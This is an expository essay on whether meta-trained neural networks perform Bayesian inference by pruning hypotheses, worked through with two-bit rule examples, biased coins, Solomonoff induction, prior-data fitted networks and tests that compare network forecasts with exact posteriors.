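# Amortized inference as learned pruning of the hypothesis space

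## The claim that networks learn by ruling hypotheses out

A neural network trained on many different tasks can often learn a new one from a few examples in its input, while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. Training on many tasks is called meta-learning, and adapting to a new task from examples in the input is called in-context learning. Large language models are the best-known case. Given a few English words and their French translations, a model will usually translate the next word correctly.

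In statistics, inference means working out from data which process produced them, and doing this afresh for each new dataset can take a great deal of computation. Amortized inference does the heavy computation once, during training, to learn a function that maps data directly to the result. A trained network may be such a function. On one account, the network has learned in training to discard, with little computation, the hypotheses that the data rule out. This account is attractive but so vague that almost any experimental result would fit it until someone specifies what the network discards and when.

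### Sixteen rules on two bits

A hypothesis is a process that could have produced the data. In meta-learning, each training task is a hypothesis. The hypothesis space is the set of hypotheses available to a learner. A very small hypothesis space is enough to show where the difficulties are.

Suppose each input is two bits, so there are four possible inputs: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each input, which makes sixteen possible rules, and a learner who knows nothing else has to consider all of them. The learner then sees that 00 and 10 both give 0, which rules out twelve. Of the four rules left, two give 0 for 01 and two give 1, and the same is true for 11. The learner has eliminated three quarters of its hypotheses but cannot predict the answers for the unseen inputs any better than before.

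Suppose instead that the learner has worked through many earlier tasks of this kind, and that they have shown that only four of the sixteen rules ever occur:

| Rule | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| first bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| opposite of first bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Seeing that 00 gives 0 now removes "always 1" and "opposite of first bit". Seeing that 10 gives 0 removes "first bit". Only "always 0" is left, so the learner answers 0 for 01 and 11, which it has never seen. (The inputs 00 and 01 would have left two rules, since all four ignore the second bit.) The examples are the same as before, so the learner knows more only because it had stopped considering the other twelve rules before it saw either example.

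Bayesian statistics describes this with weights. The prior is the weight each hypothesis has before the learner sees the current data, and the posterior is its weight afterwards. A novice's prior puts 1/16 on every rule. The experienced learner's prior puts 1/4 on each of four rules and zero on the other twelve. The hypotheses with a weight above zero are the prior's support. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data, then rescales the products to sum to one, so a weight of zero stays at zero whatever the data.

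Every label so far has been correct, but now suppose each has a 10% chance of being flipped, so that no label can eliminate either rule. If the input 10 arrives with the label 1, that label has probability 0.9 under "first bit" and 0.1 under "always 0". Starting from even odds, this observation makes the odds 9 to 1 in favor of "first bit". A second such label would make them 81 to 1, whereas a second label favoring "always 0" would return them to even.

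For the original pair of examples, 00 with label 0 and 10 with label 0, the posterior is 0.81 for "always 0", 0.09 each for "first bit" and its opposite, and 0.01 for "always 1". The posterior predictive is the average of all the hypotheses' predictions for the next observation, weighted by these probabilities. For the input 11, it gives label 1 a probability of 18%, whereas the noise-free learner would give it zero.

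### Elimination and reweighting

Decades ago, computer scientists worked out the noise-free case, in which a single contradiction is enough to rule out a hypothesis. In *Version Spaces*, Mitchell (1977) kept track of every rule that fitted the positive and negative examples so far, a set called the version space, and dropped rules that new examples contradicted. He applied the method in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules of chemical spectroscopy.

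Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, restated a related procedure, the halving algorithm, and proved a limit on its errors. The algorithm starts with a list of every rule in some finite class. For each new input, it predicts the answer given by the majority of the listed rules, then removes the rules that were wrong once the answer is known. Each mistake removes at least half the list, and the true rule is never removed, so a class of N rules allows at most log₂ N mistakes. That is four for the sixteen rules above and two for the four. An unlucky learner can make that many mistakes in both cases, because the rules split evenly on every informative input. The limit can be loose for other classes. In Littlestone's example, each rule gives 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, and the halving algorithm makes at most one mistake however many rules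 there are.

The proof also works for a version that updates its list only after a wrong forecast and otherwise keeps contradicted rules, so the same limit on mistakes applies to both versions. Making few mistakes is therefore poor evidence that a learner, including a network, removes each hypothesis as soon as the data contradict it.

Littlestone presented the halving algorithm for cases where computing resources are not a concern, because it has to keep a list of every rule that still fits the data. There are 256 possible yes-or-no rules for three input bits and more than four billion for five. Any system that benefits from elimination on problems of realistic size must work without keeping such a list.

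Noisy labels can make elimination discard the true rule. Hirsh, in *Generalizing Version Spaces*, called version spaces "fundamentally limited" by their restriction to rules strictly consistent with the data. Suppose the true rule is "always 0", and the learner sees 00 with its correct label, 0, and then 10 with a flipped label, 1. Elimination permanently removes "always 0" and leaves only "first bit". If the learner then sees 11 with its correct label, 0, no rules remain. After the same three labels, a Bayesian learner that accounts for the noise assigns 45% probability to "always 0" and 45% to "first bit", and it will need only a few more examples to tell them apart.

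Elimination is the special case of Bayesian reweighting in which every hypothesis gives every outcome a probability of zero or one. Text rarely fits this case, because almost any continuation has a nonzero probability under almost any hypothesis about who is writing and why. For language models, "ruling out" therefore mostly means shifting weight from some hypotheses to others.

### What a prior costs

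Log loss is the usual score for probabilistic forecasts and the usual objective in training networks. It is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. The loss is one bit if that probability was 50%, zero if it was 100%, and infinite if it was 0%.

Compare a Bayesian learner with a forecaster who knows the true hypothesis from the start. The probability that the learner gives to the whole run of data is a sum over hypotheses, and one term of that sum is the prior weight of the true hypothesis, w, times the probability that the true hypothesis gives to the data. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as this one term. Take minus the logarithm of both sides, and the learner's total excess log loss over the informed forecaster comes out at no more than

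log₂(1/w) bits.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya, Wenliang and colleagues, 2026), a review of work on networks as Bayesian predictors, stresses that this is added only once and does not grow with the length of the data.

Sixteen equally weighted rules give a bound of 4 bits, and four give 2. Without noise, the learner's total excess loss equals the bound. With four rules, it loses one bit on the first label for an input that begins with 0, one on the first label for an input that begins with 1, and nothing afterwards. With sixteen, it loses one bit on the first label for each of the four inputs. Knowing that twelve of the rules never occur therefore reduces the loss by two bits on every new task. Noise only spreads the loss over more labels. The excess loss so far equals the logarithm of the true rule's posterior weight divided by its prior weight,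 so a learner whose weight on the true rule has risen from 0.25 to 0.81 has incurred about 1.7 of its 2 bits.

The saving carries the risk of excluding the true rule. If that rule is "second bit", one of the excluded twelve, its prior weight is zero and the bound is infinite. Without noise, a learner that has seen 00 and 10 both give 0 is certain that 01 also gives 0, so its loss is infinite when 01 gives 1. With noise, it avoids the infinite loss but still cannot learn the rule. All four of its hypotheses ignore the second bit, so if the inputs are equally frequent, its forecasts do no better than a coin flip, however long the task goes on.

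All this concerns the exact Bayesian calculation. A network that approximates it adds its own errors, which Genewein and colleagues call the amortization gap. They express the gap as a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two agree. A network will have a gap if it has too little capacity or training data, or if its training stops short of the best solution.

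### Solomonoff induction and the case for skipping programs

The idea that learners get faster by pruning applies naturally to a much larger hypothesis space. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction, whose hypotheses are all possible computer programs. The data are a growing string of symbols, usually bits. In the formulation of *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025), a program of length ℓ bits has a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The predicted probability that the next bit is a 1 is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with the data so far followed by a 1, divided by the total weight of all programs whose output begins with the data so far.

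Leike and Hutter's *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (2015) distinguishes three things that can happen to a program when a new symbol arrives. The program may have printed a different symbol, in which case the data falsify it. It may have printed the right symbol, in which case it survives. Or it may print nothing further because it has entered an infinite loop. Nobody can compute Solomonoff's forecasts exactly, because no general method can tell a looping program from a slow one and because the forecasts sum over infinitely many programs.

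The method is still hard to beat as a theoretical standard. The bound on excess log loss carries over, so if the true process corresponds to a program of ℓ bits, the total excess is at most ℓ bits. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) concludes from this that the expected excess per symbol tends to zero as observations accumulate. Some advocates have gone further and seen Solomonoff's prior as a solution to the problem of induction itself. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, starts from the opposing view that a prior expresses inductive assumptions, which nobody can justify in any absolute sense, and that in this sense no prior is universal. The choice of programming language introduces some of these assumptions because it determines which programs are short. For example, a language with a one-symbol command for "second bit" would favour that rule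 from the outset. Genewein and colleagues point out that changing the language alters the length of a string's shortest program by at most a constant, but that this constant can be large when the strings are short.

On 5 September 2024 Daniel C, a master's student in applied mathematics, published *What program structures enable efficient induction?* on LessWrong, a forum widely read in AI alignment. Daniel C argues that each new bit of data falsifies infinitely many programs, so a learner that looks for the shortest program to fit its observations could learn to skip those already falsified. Learning to do this takes time and computation at the start but makes every later search more efficient. Daniel C offers this as a mental model of why agents with more experience adapt faster, since they have fewer hypotheses left to choose from.

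Daniel C suggests that a learner could skip falsified programs without first checking each one by searching through a compressed code, in which falsified programs have no code word and likelier survivors have shorter ones. The two-bit example has a code of this kind. Naming one of sixteen rules takes four bits, but naming one of the four that occur takes two. Each code word gives the answer for inputs that begin with 0, then the answer for inputs that begin with 1, so "always 0" becomes 00 and "first bit" becomes 01. No code word stands for an excluded rule, so a search through code words never considers one. Daniel C also raises the possibility of programs made of loosely coupled parts, so that a failed prediction would require repairing one part rather than starting a new search.

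The learner has to find the code first, and Daniel C concedes that this is another induction problem. This is a large concession, because the learner benefits only insofar as it can efficiently find an approximation to the code that generalizes. Suppose the four rules are equally common and the learner has seen ten tasks. The chance that at least one rule has not yet appeared is about one in five. If so, a code for only the rules seen so far fits the ten tasks perfectly but has no codeword for a rule that will appear later. The code that ignores the second bit fits equally well and does have a codeword for that rule. The learner cannot tell from the ten tasks alone which code is better. Daniel C proposes repeating the step, with a compressed code for codes, then one for those, and so on. He does not say where this would stop or what resources it would take, and the post contains no experiment.

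The idea that learning means ruling hypotheses out also needs adjusting before it fits a network. Daniel C, acknowledging caveats, describes induction as a search for the shortest program that fits the data. Solomonoff's method, as Genewein and colleagues emphasize, keeps every program that fits and weights them all. A search can stop at the first program that fits, but prediction requires adding up the weights of all the fitting programs that predict each possible next symbol. Skipping the falsified programs doesn't remove that work.

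A more serious mismatch is in the data. Solomonoff's learner sees a single stream, in which a falsified program stays falsified. A network in meta-learning sees many separate tasks, and a rule that fails in one may be right in the next. The network can carry over the knowledge that some rules never occur, but the evidence for this is statistical. If all sixteen rules were equally common, the chance that ten tasks in a row would come from one given set of four would be about one in a million, so ten such tasks are strong evidence against equal frequencies. They are almost no evidence against a rule that governs one task in a thousand, since even a hundred training tasks would miss that rule about nine times in ten.

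### Three readings of the claim

The statement that a trained network rules hypotheses out can therefore mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

According to the training-time exclusion reading, training removes hypotheses from the learned prior before the network sees any example of the current task. Genewein and colleagues give this reading some theoretical support by arguing that training on log loss leads, under ideal conditions, to a Bayesian predictor whose hypotheses are the training tasks. If the reading holds, a network trained only on the four rules should make firm forecasts for 01 and 11 after seeing 00 give 0 and 10 give 0, whereas a learner with all sixteen rules would stay at 50%. The network should also keep failing on a task governed by "second bit", however many examples it gets.

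The test on "second bit" is the harder one to run properly, because a rule that training has made improbable initially looks the same as one that training has removed. Suppose the labels have 10% noise and "second bit" retains a thousandth of the weight of "always 0". Each label that fits "second bit" and conflicts with "always 0" multiplies the odds in favor of "second bit" by nine, so four such labels make it the more probable of the two. A network that fails at first and then recovers in this way has kept the rule at a low weight. That result would refute the claim that training excludes rules, but not the weaker claim that training shifts the prior. If the network learned "second bit" as quickly as "first bit", that would refute the weaker claim too. Interpreting persistent failure requires a control, which is an identical network trained on all sixteen rules. If the control also fails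 on "second bit", the cause may be the architecture or the training procedure, and the failure can't be attributed to the exclusion of untrained rules.

On one reading of the claim, in-context exclusion, the network gives less weight to hypotheses that the current input contradicts. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) uses the phrase "hypothesis elimination" for a task of this sort, in which contradicted answers must get a probability of zero. If a network does this, its forecast should move by the amount Bayes' rule requires, which is to zero when there is no noise and by a factor of nine in the odds when 10% of labels are flipped.

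Correct answers don't establish that a network rules hypotheses out, because simpler procedures produce them too. For example, a network could copy the label of the most similar earlier input. After seeing 00 give 0 and 10 give 1, it would predict 0 for 01 and 1 for 11, exactly as the rule "first bit" does. Copying and exclusion give different results if the examples are instead 00 giving 0 and 11 giving 1. Exclusion still leaves only "first bit" out of the four rules, which predicts 0 for 01 and 1 for 10. But 01 and 10 each differ by one bit from both examples, so copying the most similar input gives no answer. If a network were uncertain here, that would be evidence against in-context exclusion. So would predictions that depended on the order of the examples, since in this set-up Bayes' rule only multiplies probabilities, and their order doesn't affect the product. If a network treated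 one noisy label as final and later labels could not change its predictions, it would be eliminating hypotheses when it should be reweighting them.

Even a perfect match in the forecasts does not show how the network produces them. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, a 2026 study of networks that choose between two hypotheses, uses the classical result that the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two hypotheses give to the data is a sufficient statistic, a summary of past data that predicts the future as well as the full data do. For "first bit" against "always 0", the summary is a single running count: among inputs that begin with 1, the number of labels that were 1 minus the number that were 0. The odds are nine to the power of that count. Two such counts are enough for the four rules with equal prior weights, and four are enough for the sixteen. With five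 input bits, 32 counts can replace a list of more than four billion rules. A network that kept these counts would make exactly the same forecasts as an ideal Bayesian, but nothing inside it would correspond to a rule or to the removal of one. Any claim about an internal list of candidates therefore needs evidence from the network's internal workings.

In the reading closest to Daniel C's post, saved search, the network is fast because it never evaluates hypotheses already ruled out. This is a claim about computation, so forecasts alone are not enough to test it. Taken literally, it implies that the network should do less work per forecast as examples accumulate and fewer hypotheses remain. In a standard transformer, the design behind most large language models, the work does not shrink. Each new piece of input passes through the same layers, and attention, the operation that combines it with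 earlier input, takes more computation as the input gets longer.

The skipping may still have taken place in training. If so, the trained network should reach a given accuracy with less computation than an explicit search through the hypotheses, even one that uses shortcuts, and over enough tasks it should save more computation than its training used. If it never does, the claim of a net saving is false. If the network turns out to work by counts, the pruning explanation is wrong even if the network is very fast. Four counts hold the evidence about all sixteen rules whether or not the learner has ruled any of them out, so there would have been no search to shorten.

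## How training on many tasks builds Bayes' rule into a network

The idea that neural networks rule out hypotheses assumes that training leads them to follow Bayes' rule, at least roughly, even though nobody programs it in. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard explanation. It shows that the ideal result of ordinary training on log loss is a Bayesian predictor, provided that each training sequence comes from a randomly drawn task and the network is never told which one.

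### The training loop

Suppose there are two tasks, each of which is to predict the tosses of a coin. One coin lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. For each sequence of tosses, the training program resets the network's memory to a fixed starting state and picks one of the coins at random. The network forecasts the first toss by assigning probabilities to heads and tails. The program then tosses the coin and records the network's log loss. The network updates its memory with the result and forecasts the next toss, and this continues to the end of the sequence. Only after a whole batch of sequences does the program add up the losses and adjust the weights slightly to lower the total. Training consists of many such adjustments.

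The network never receives the identity of the coin. If it did, its best forecast would be 80% or 20% on every toss, with an average loss of 0.72 bits, and the earlier tosses would not help. Without the coin's identity, a network that ignored the earlier tosses could do no better than forecast 50% every time and lose one bit per toss. Forecasting 80% every time would lose an average of 0.72 bits per toss on one coin and 1.92 on the other. To do better, the network has to infer from the tosses so far which coin is probably being tossed. A network that did this perfectly would lose one bit on the first toss, an average of 0.90 on the second and 0.86 on the third, and its average loss would keep falling towards 0.72. Over a whole sequence of any length, it would lose on average at most one bit more than a forecaster who knew the coin, which is the bound log₂(1/w) for a prior weight w of one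 half.

Because the weights stay fixed during a sequence, the network can adapt to the coin only through its memory. This is why the program resets the memory. Otherwise the network would start each sequence with evidence about a coin that may no longer be in play. (Ortega and colleagues argue that a similar kind of learning can also arise in one unbroken stream, with no task labels or resets.)

### Sampling as a filter

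Counting sequences shows how Bayes' rule arises. Suppose we have 1,000 training sequences, 500 from each coin, and each result occurs in exact proportion to its probability.

| Tosses so far | Sequences | From the 80% coin | From the 20% coin | Next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 (50%) |
| heads | 500 | 400 | 100 | 340 (68%) |
| heads, heads | 340 | 320 | 20 | 260 (76%) |
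| heads, tails | 160 | 80 | 80 | 80 (50%) |

Of the 500 sequences that begin with heads, 400 come from the 80% coin and 100 from the other. The next toss is heads in 320 of the 400 and in 20 of the 100, which makes 340 of the 500, or 68%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure. After one heads, the posterior weights of the coins are 0.8 and 0.2, and the posterior predictive for heads is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

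The 340 came from sampling alone, without anyone computing a posterior. The 20% coin seldom produces a sequence that begins with heads, so few of the sequences that begin with heads come from it. Ortega and colleagues describe such data as filtered by Bayes' rule, and Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, call any transformer trained on such data a "Bayes-filtered transformer".

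Sampling can also produce the outright eliminations of the two-bit example. Suppose that training draws equally from the four rules that occur there, the labels have no noise, and every task begins with the inputs 00 and 10. Of 1,000 tasks, about 250 have the label 0 for both inputs. All of these follow "always 0", so the label for 11 is 0 in every one, and a network has no exception from which to learn to hedge. No training task follows "second bit". The frequencies of the training data therefore reflect both in-context exclusion and training-time exclusion. Whether the network also makes these exclusions depends on how closely its forecasts match those frequencies.

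### Why log loss leads to the posterior predictive

Log loss rewards forecasts that match the frequencies. Take the 500 sequences that begin with heads, and let q be the probability of heads that the network gives for the second toss. Its total loss on that toss is

340 × log₂(1/q) + 160 × log₂(1/(1 − q)) bits.

The total is 500 bits if q is 50%, 481 if q is 80%, and reaches its minimum of 452 if q is 68%. A forecast of 80% would be correct if a single heads proved that the coin was the 80% one, so if a network ruled out the other coin this early, its total would be 29 bits above the minimum.

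The same calculation works for any history. Let p be the proportion of training sequences with that history in which the next toss is heads. The average loss is −p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂(1 − q). Setting its derivative with respect to q to zero gives p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), so q = p. Any other forecast adds p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) bits to the average loss, which is the KL divergence between the frequencies and the forecast.

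With enough data, p is the posterior predictive. Sequences that share a history come from each task in proportion to that task's posterior weight, and each task then contributes its own probability for the next symbol:

P(next | past) = Σ P(task | past) × P(next | task, past),

where the sum runs over the tasks. The training loss adds up the losses for all histories, each weighted by how often it occurs. A network that could set its forecast for each history separately would therefore minimize the total by giving the posterior predictive every time.

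Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) prove this for whole sequences in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. A network's expected loss exceeds that of the exact Bayesian predictor by the KL divergence between the probabilities the two assign to complete sequences, so the excess is zero only when they agree. Feder and Urbanke (2026) point out in *Learning Source Structure* that researchers can use the excess loss to measure how far a network still is from the Bayesian forecast, and can calculate it without knowing which task produced each sequence.

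The ideal output depends on the loss function. If a network predicts a number and training penalizes its squared error, the ideal output is the mean of the posterior predictive distribution, and the rest of the distribution is lost. For this case, *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) splits the network's expected error into its distance from the Bayesian prediction and the remaining uncertainty about the task. More training can reduce the distance, but only more examples of the current task can reduce the uncertainty.

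### Memory as a summary of the past

A network with a limited memory cannot store every history separately, and usually it has no need to. Suppose the training program draws a coin's probability of heads uniformly from the range between 0 and 1. The posterior predictive for heads is then

(heads + 1) / (tosses + 2),

counting the tosses seen so far. To see why, simulate the coin with random numbers between 0 and 1. One number sets the coin's bias, and each toss draws another number and counts as heads if it is lower than the first. After n tosses there are n + 1 numbers on the line, with n + 2 gaps between and around them, and the next number is equally likely to land in any gap. If h of the tosses were heads, h + 1 of the gaps lie below the number that sets the bias.

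The forecast starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 after one heads. It returns to 1/2 after one heads and one tails, in either order, because the formula uses only the counts. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences but only 11 possible pairs of counts. The pair is a sufficient statistic, so a network that stores it doesn't need to store the order. Ortega and colleagues describe a network of this kind as a state machine. Each toss moves its memory from one state to another, and the state determines the forecast. The states form a grid when drawn as a diagram, with each heads moving one step in one direction and each tails moving one step in another.

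Ortega and colleagues also looked for this grid in a trained network. They trained a small recurrent network, which updates a fixed set of memory values after each symbol, on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses. When they plotted its memory states along the two directions in which the states varied most, the points formed a pattern much like the grid. Training does not guarantee such a compact set of states. The network can use different memory states for "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" without increasing the loss, as long as both lead to the same forecast. Ortega and colleagues note that runs from different random starting weights can produce different state machines.

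The training tasks determine which summary of the flips is enough. For the 80% and 20% coins, the odds in favor of the 80% coin are 4 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails, so the network needs only that difference. A single heads leads to the same forecast as heads, tails, heads. The tasks also determine which forecast follows from a given summary. After ten heads in a row, a network trained on uniformly drawn coins should give heads a probability of 11/12, or 92%. A network trained on the two coins should give 80%, since no coin in its training had a higher chance of heads.

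A standard transformer looks back at the earlier symbols each time it makes a forecast, rather than updating a fixed set of memory values. Feder and Urbanke suggest that attention could pick out the relevant earlier symbols and accumulate the sufficient statistics, and that the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, could then convert those statistics into a forecast. For example, in a sequence where each symbol depends only on the one before it, attention could find the earlier occurrences of the current symbol and count what followed them. The learned prior would then be in the conversion from counts to forecasts. Training would have excluded a 90% coin from the two-coin network by shaping a curve that levels off at 80%, rather than by deleting that coin from a list.

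### Prior-data fitted networks

Much statistical work starts from a table of examples whose order carries no information. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, adapted the training loop to this case and called the result a prior-data fitted network. The researcher first chooses a prior over tasks. The training program then repeatedly draws a task from this prior, generates a dataset from the task, hides some labels and has a transformer predict them from the other examples. For the two-bit rules, it might draw "first bit", show that 00 gives 0 and 10 gives 1, and have the transformer predict the label of 11. The program varies the number of visible examples so that one network learns to handle datasets of different sizes. Müller and colleagues also left out the positional information that transformers normally receive, so reordering the examples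 cannot change the prediction.

The mathematics is the same as for the coins. Müller and colleagues prove that the training loss equals the expected KL divergence between the posterior predictive and the network's forecast, plus a constant that does not depend on the network. If the network can represent the posterior predictive, the network that minimizes the loss matches it exactly.

The method needs only a program that can generate datasets from the prior. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the usual way to approximate a posterior by random sampling, needs a formula for the posterior that is correct up to a constant factor. Variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, needs a formula for the joint probability of task and data. Researchers can therefore use the method with the many simulators that are easy to run but provide neither formula.

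*Position* (2025), a paper arguing for wider use of these networks, notes that they approximate the forecast directly, without first forming a posterior over the hidden variables. Researchers who want the posterior can instead train a network to predict the hidden variables. *Fitting Bayesian stable isotope mixing models in under a second* (2026) does this to estimate the proportions of different foods in a diet. The program draws proportions from a prior, simulates measurements from them, and trains the network to recover the proportions from the measurements. The network outputs a histogram with 1,000 bins. Such histograms are common in prior-data fitted networks, including TabPFN, a well-known model for tabular data, but the bins limit accuracy. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, show that the ideal output is a binned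 version of the posterior predictive, which approaches the true one as the bins become narrower.

As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a network that amortizes inference in this way inherits the assumptions built into its training tasks. A researcher who changes the prior must therefore retrain the network.

### The conditions of the theorem

The theorem holds only if the network can represent the posterior predictive. Suppose a network's memory could hold only the most recent toss. For the 80% and 20% coins, its best forecast would be a 68% chance that the next toss repeats the last one. Its average loss would stay at 0.90 bits per toss however long the sequence, while the exact predictor's loss would fall towards 0.72. Training would still find the best forecast this network could make, but that forecast would use none of the evidence from earlier tosses.

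Training must also reach the minimum. Ortega and colleagues call this "a very strong assumption", because success depends on the architecture, the optimizer and the complexity of the tasks. In addition, the program can only ever estimate the expected loss from a finite sample of sequences. Wakayama and Suzuki calculate how much this matters for a simplified transformer that averages over its examples. For a network with m learned features, trained on N sequences of length p, they bound the squared distance from the Bayesian prediction by a sum of three terms, ignoring constants and logarithms:

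m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N.

Here d is the number of dimensions in each example, and α measures how smoothly the Bayesian prediction responds to changes in the examples. A larger m lets the network represent the prediction more finely but requires more training data. Longer sequences help only with the middle term. Each sequence brings a new task, so the last term means that a lot of data from a few tasks cannot replace a wide range of tasks.

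Finally, the test tasks must come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Suppose a network trained on the 80% and 20% coins is tested on one that lands heads 90% of the time. An exact Bayesian predictor with the two-coin prior would soon forecast 80% almost constantly. It would then lose about 0.05 bits more per toss than a predictor that knew the true probability, and more tosses would not reduce this gap. The same problem arises in applied work. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) describes how the synthetic training data act as an implicit prior, which can bias estimates of cause and effect when it differs from the process that generated the real data.

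The theorem covers only data that the training tasks can produce. If the labels are free of noise and training uses only the four rules, no task ever gives 0 for 00 and 1 for 01. The network's forecast after such a history does not affect its training loss, and Bayes' rule is undefined there because every hypothesis has a posterior weight of zero before rescaling. Flipping 10% of the labels solves this problem in principle, because every history becomes possible, and the exact predictor stays at 50% after a balanced run of examples from "second bit". But for eight inputs, two of each kind, the four rules produce the labels of "second bit" only about once in 15,000 tasks. For sixteen inputs, four of each kind, they do so about once in 230 million. A network could therefore learn "second bit" from a long run of examples with almost no increase in its training loss. Such learning would count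 against training-time exclusion, but it would be compatible with nearly perfect training.

Datasets larger than any in training raise a similar difficulty. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, starts from the surprising observation that these networks keep getting more accurate on such datasets, and explains it without Bayes' rule. Nagler treats the network as a predictor tuned in advance but never fitted to the dataset at hand. As the dataset grows, the network's random error vanishes if each example's influence on the forecast does. Its systematic error vanishes only if the forecast also relies on examples close to the query. The transformer design that Nagler analyzed ensures that each example's influence shrinks, but not that the forecast relies on nearby examples. More data should therefore help such a network up to a point, but may not bring it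 to the right answer.

### Different computations, the same forecast

The proof identifies the best forecasts, whatever method produces them. Agarwal and colleagues stress that it does not depend on the architecture and does not establish whether a given network can represent or learn the solution.

In one common case, each task is a linear function with coefficients drawn from a normal distribution, and the data contain normally distributed noise. The mean of the posterior predictive is then exactly the prediction of ridge regression, which fits a line or plane by least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. A network that ran ridge regression on its examples would therefore match the Bayesian average without comparing candidate functions. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) combines two views of in-context learning that can seem to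 conflict. In its account, pretraining targets Bayes' rule, and the network learns the rule through an algorithm that it runs on the examples.

Kang and colleagues give a detailed construction of this kind for Gaussian processes, a standard prior over smooth functions. They choose a transformer's weights by hand so that each attention layer performs one step of an iterative method for solving linear equations. The mean and variance of the forecast approach their exact values, with an error that shrinks exponentially in the number of layers, and a small final network converts the two numbers into binned probabilities. The transformer never holds a set of candidate functions or discards one. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

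The theorem concerns only the lowest point of the loss, so it doesn't explain how training reaches a Bayesian solution. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps and may settle somewhere else, or reach equally good forecasts through different internal computations. Agarwal and colleagues argue in a companion paper that gradient training tends to produce Bayesian structure on its own.

The theorem therefore does not support the saved search reading, in which a network is fast because it never checks hypotheses already ruled out. For sequences of ten tosses, a lookup table with an entry for each of the 1,023 histories that can precede a toss would achieve the minimum loss, and so would a pair of counters or a program that checked every hypothesis before each forecast. These methods differ greatly in memory and computation, but log loss depends only on the forecasts, so it cannot distinguish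 between them.

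## Comparing a network's predictions with the exact posterior

Log loss is lowest at the Bayesian forecast, but a network may be too small to produce that forecast, or training may end before the network learns to. Researchers therefore check trained networks against the exact answer. They choose a family of tasks for which a formula or a fast program gives the posterior predictive, and which is large enough that no network could store an answer for every case. They train a network on random tasks from the family, give the network and the exact predictor the same new sequences, and compare the two forecasts at every position.

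In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) ran an early version of this check on 14 tasks of 20 steps each. In ten of them, the network predicted draws from a distribution with an unknown parameter, such as a coin with an unknown bias. In the other four, which were bandit problems, it repeatedly chose between two levers with unknown average payoffs. The networks were LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what the memory keeps. For the prediction tasks, they summed the KL divergence from the exact predictor over the 20 steps, which gives the network's expected excess loss for a whole episode. For the bandit problems, they compared rewards, because several strategies can be equally good. Over ten training runs per task, they found the networks' behavior "virtually indistinguishable" from the exact solution.

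The bandit result is the weaker of the two because comparing average rewards misses any difference in choices that doesn't lower the reward, and lucky episodes can offset unlucky ones. The forecasting result is also limited because some of the tasks are small. A coin can produce only about a million sequences of 20 tosses, so training could have covered most of the test cases. The networks still probably didn't store a table of answers, because their layers were only 32 units wide and networks trained on 20 steps kept forecasting well when episodes ran to 30.

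Mikulik and colleagues also trained networks without a memory, which saw only a fixed window of recent observations. Short windows hurt performance badly. With a window as long as the whole episode, performance almost recovered on some tasks but leveled off below the LSTM's on others. Access to all the evidence was therefore not always enough for a network to learn to use it.

### Measures of agreement

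A common way to compare two forecasts is by their entropy, which measures how spread out each one is. Entropy is the average of log₂(1/p) over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability p. A forecast that gives one outcome a probability of 1 has zero entropy, and one that gives equal probability to n outcomes has log₂ n bits. If a network's entropy matches the exact entropy at every position, the network is as uncertain as the evidence warrants.

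A network's predictions can have the same entropy as the exact ones and still be wrong. For example, forecasts of 80% heads and 20% heads both have an entropy of 0.72 bits. If the exact forecast is 80% and the network gives 20%, the entropy error is zero, but the network's log loss is higher by an average of 1.2 bits per toss. The KL divergence, Σ p log₂(p/q), where p is the exact probability and q is the network's, equals this extra loss, so it detects the error.

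Averages can hide errors as well. Suppose the exact entropy at some position is zero in half of the test sequences and two bits in the other half. A network that always has an entropy of one bit matches the average but is wrong by one bit in every sequence. KL divergences cannot cancel like this because they are never negative, but a network that fails badly on one sequence in a thousand can still have a low average divergence. The divergence by position and the worst sequences are therefore worth reporting too.

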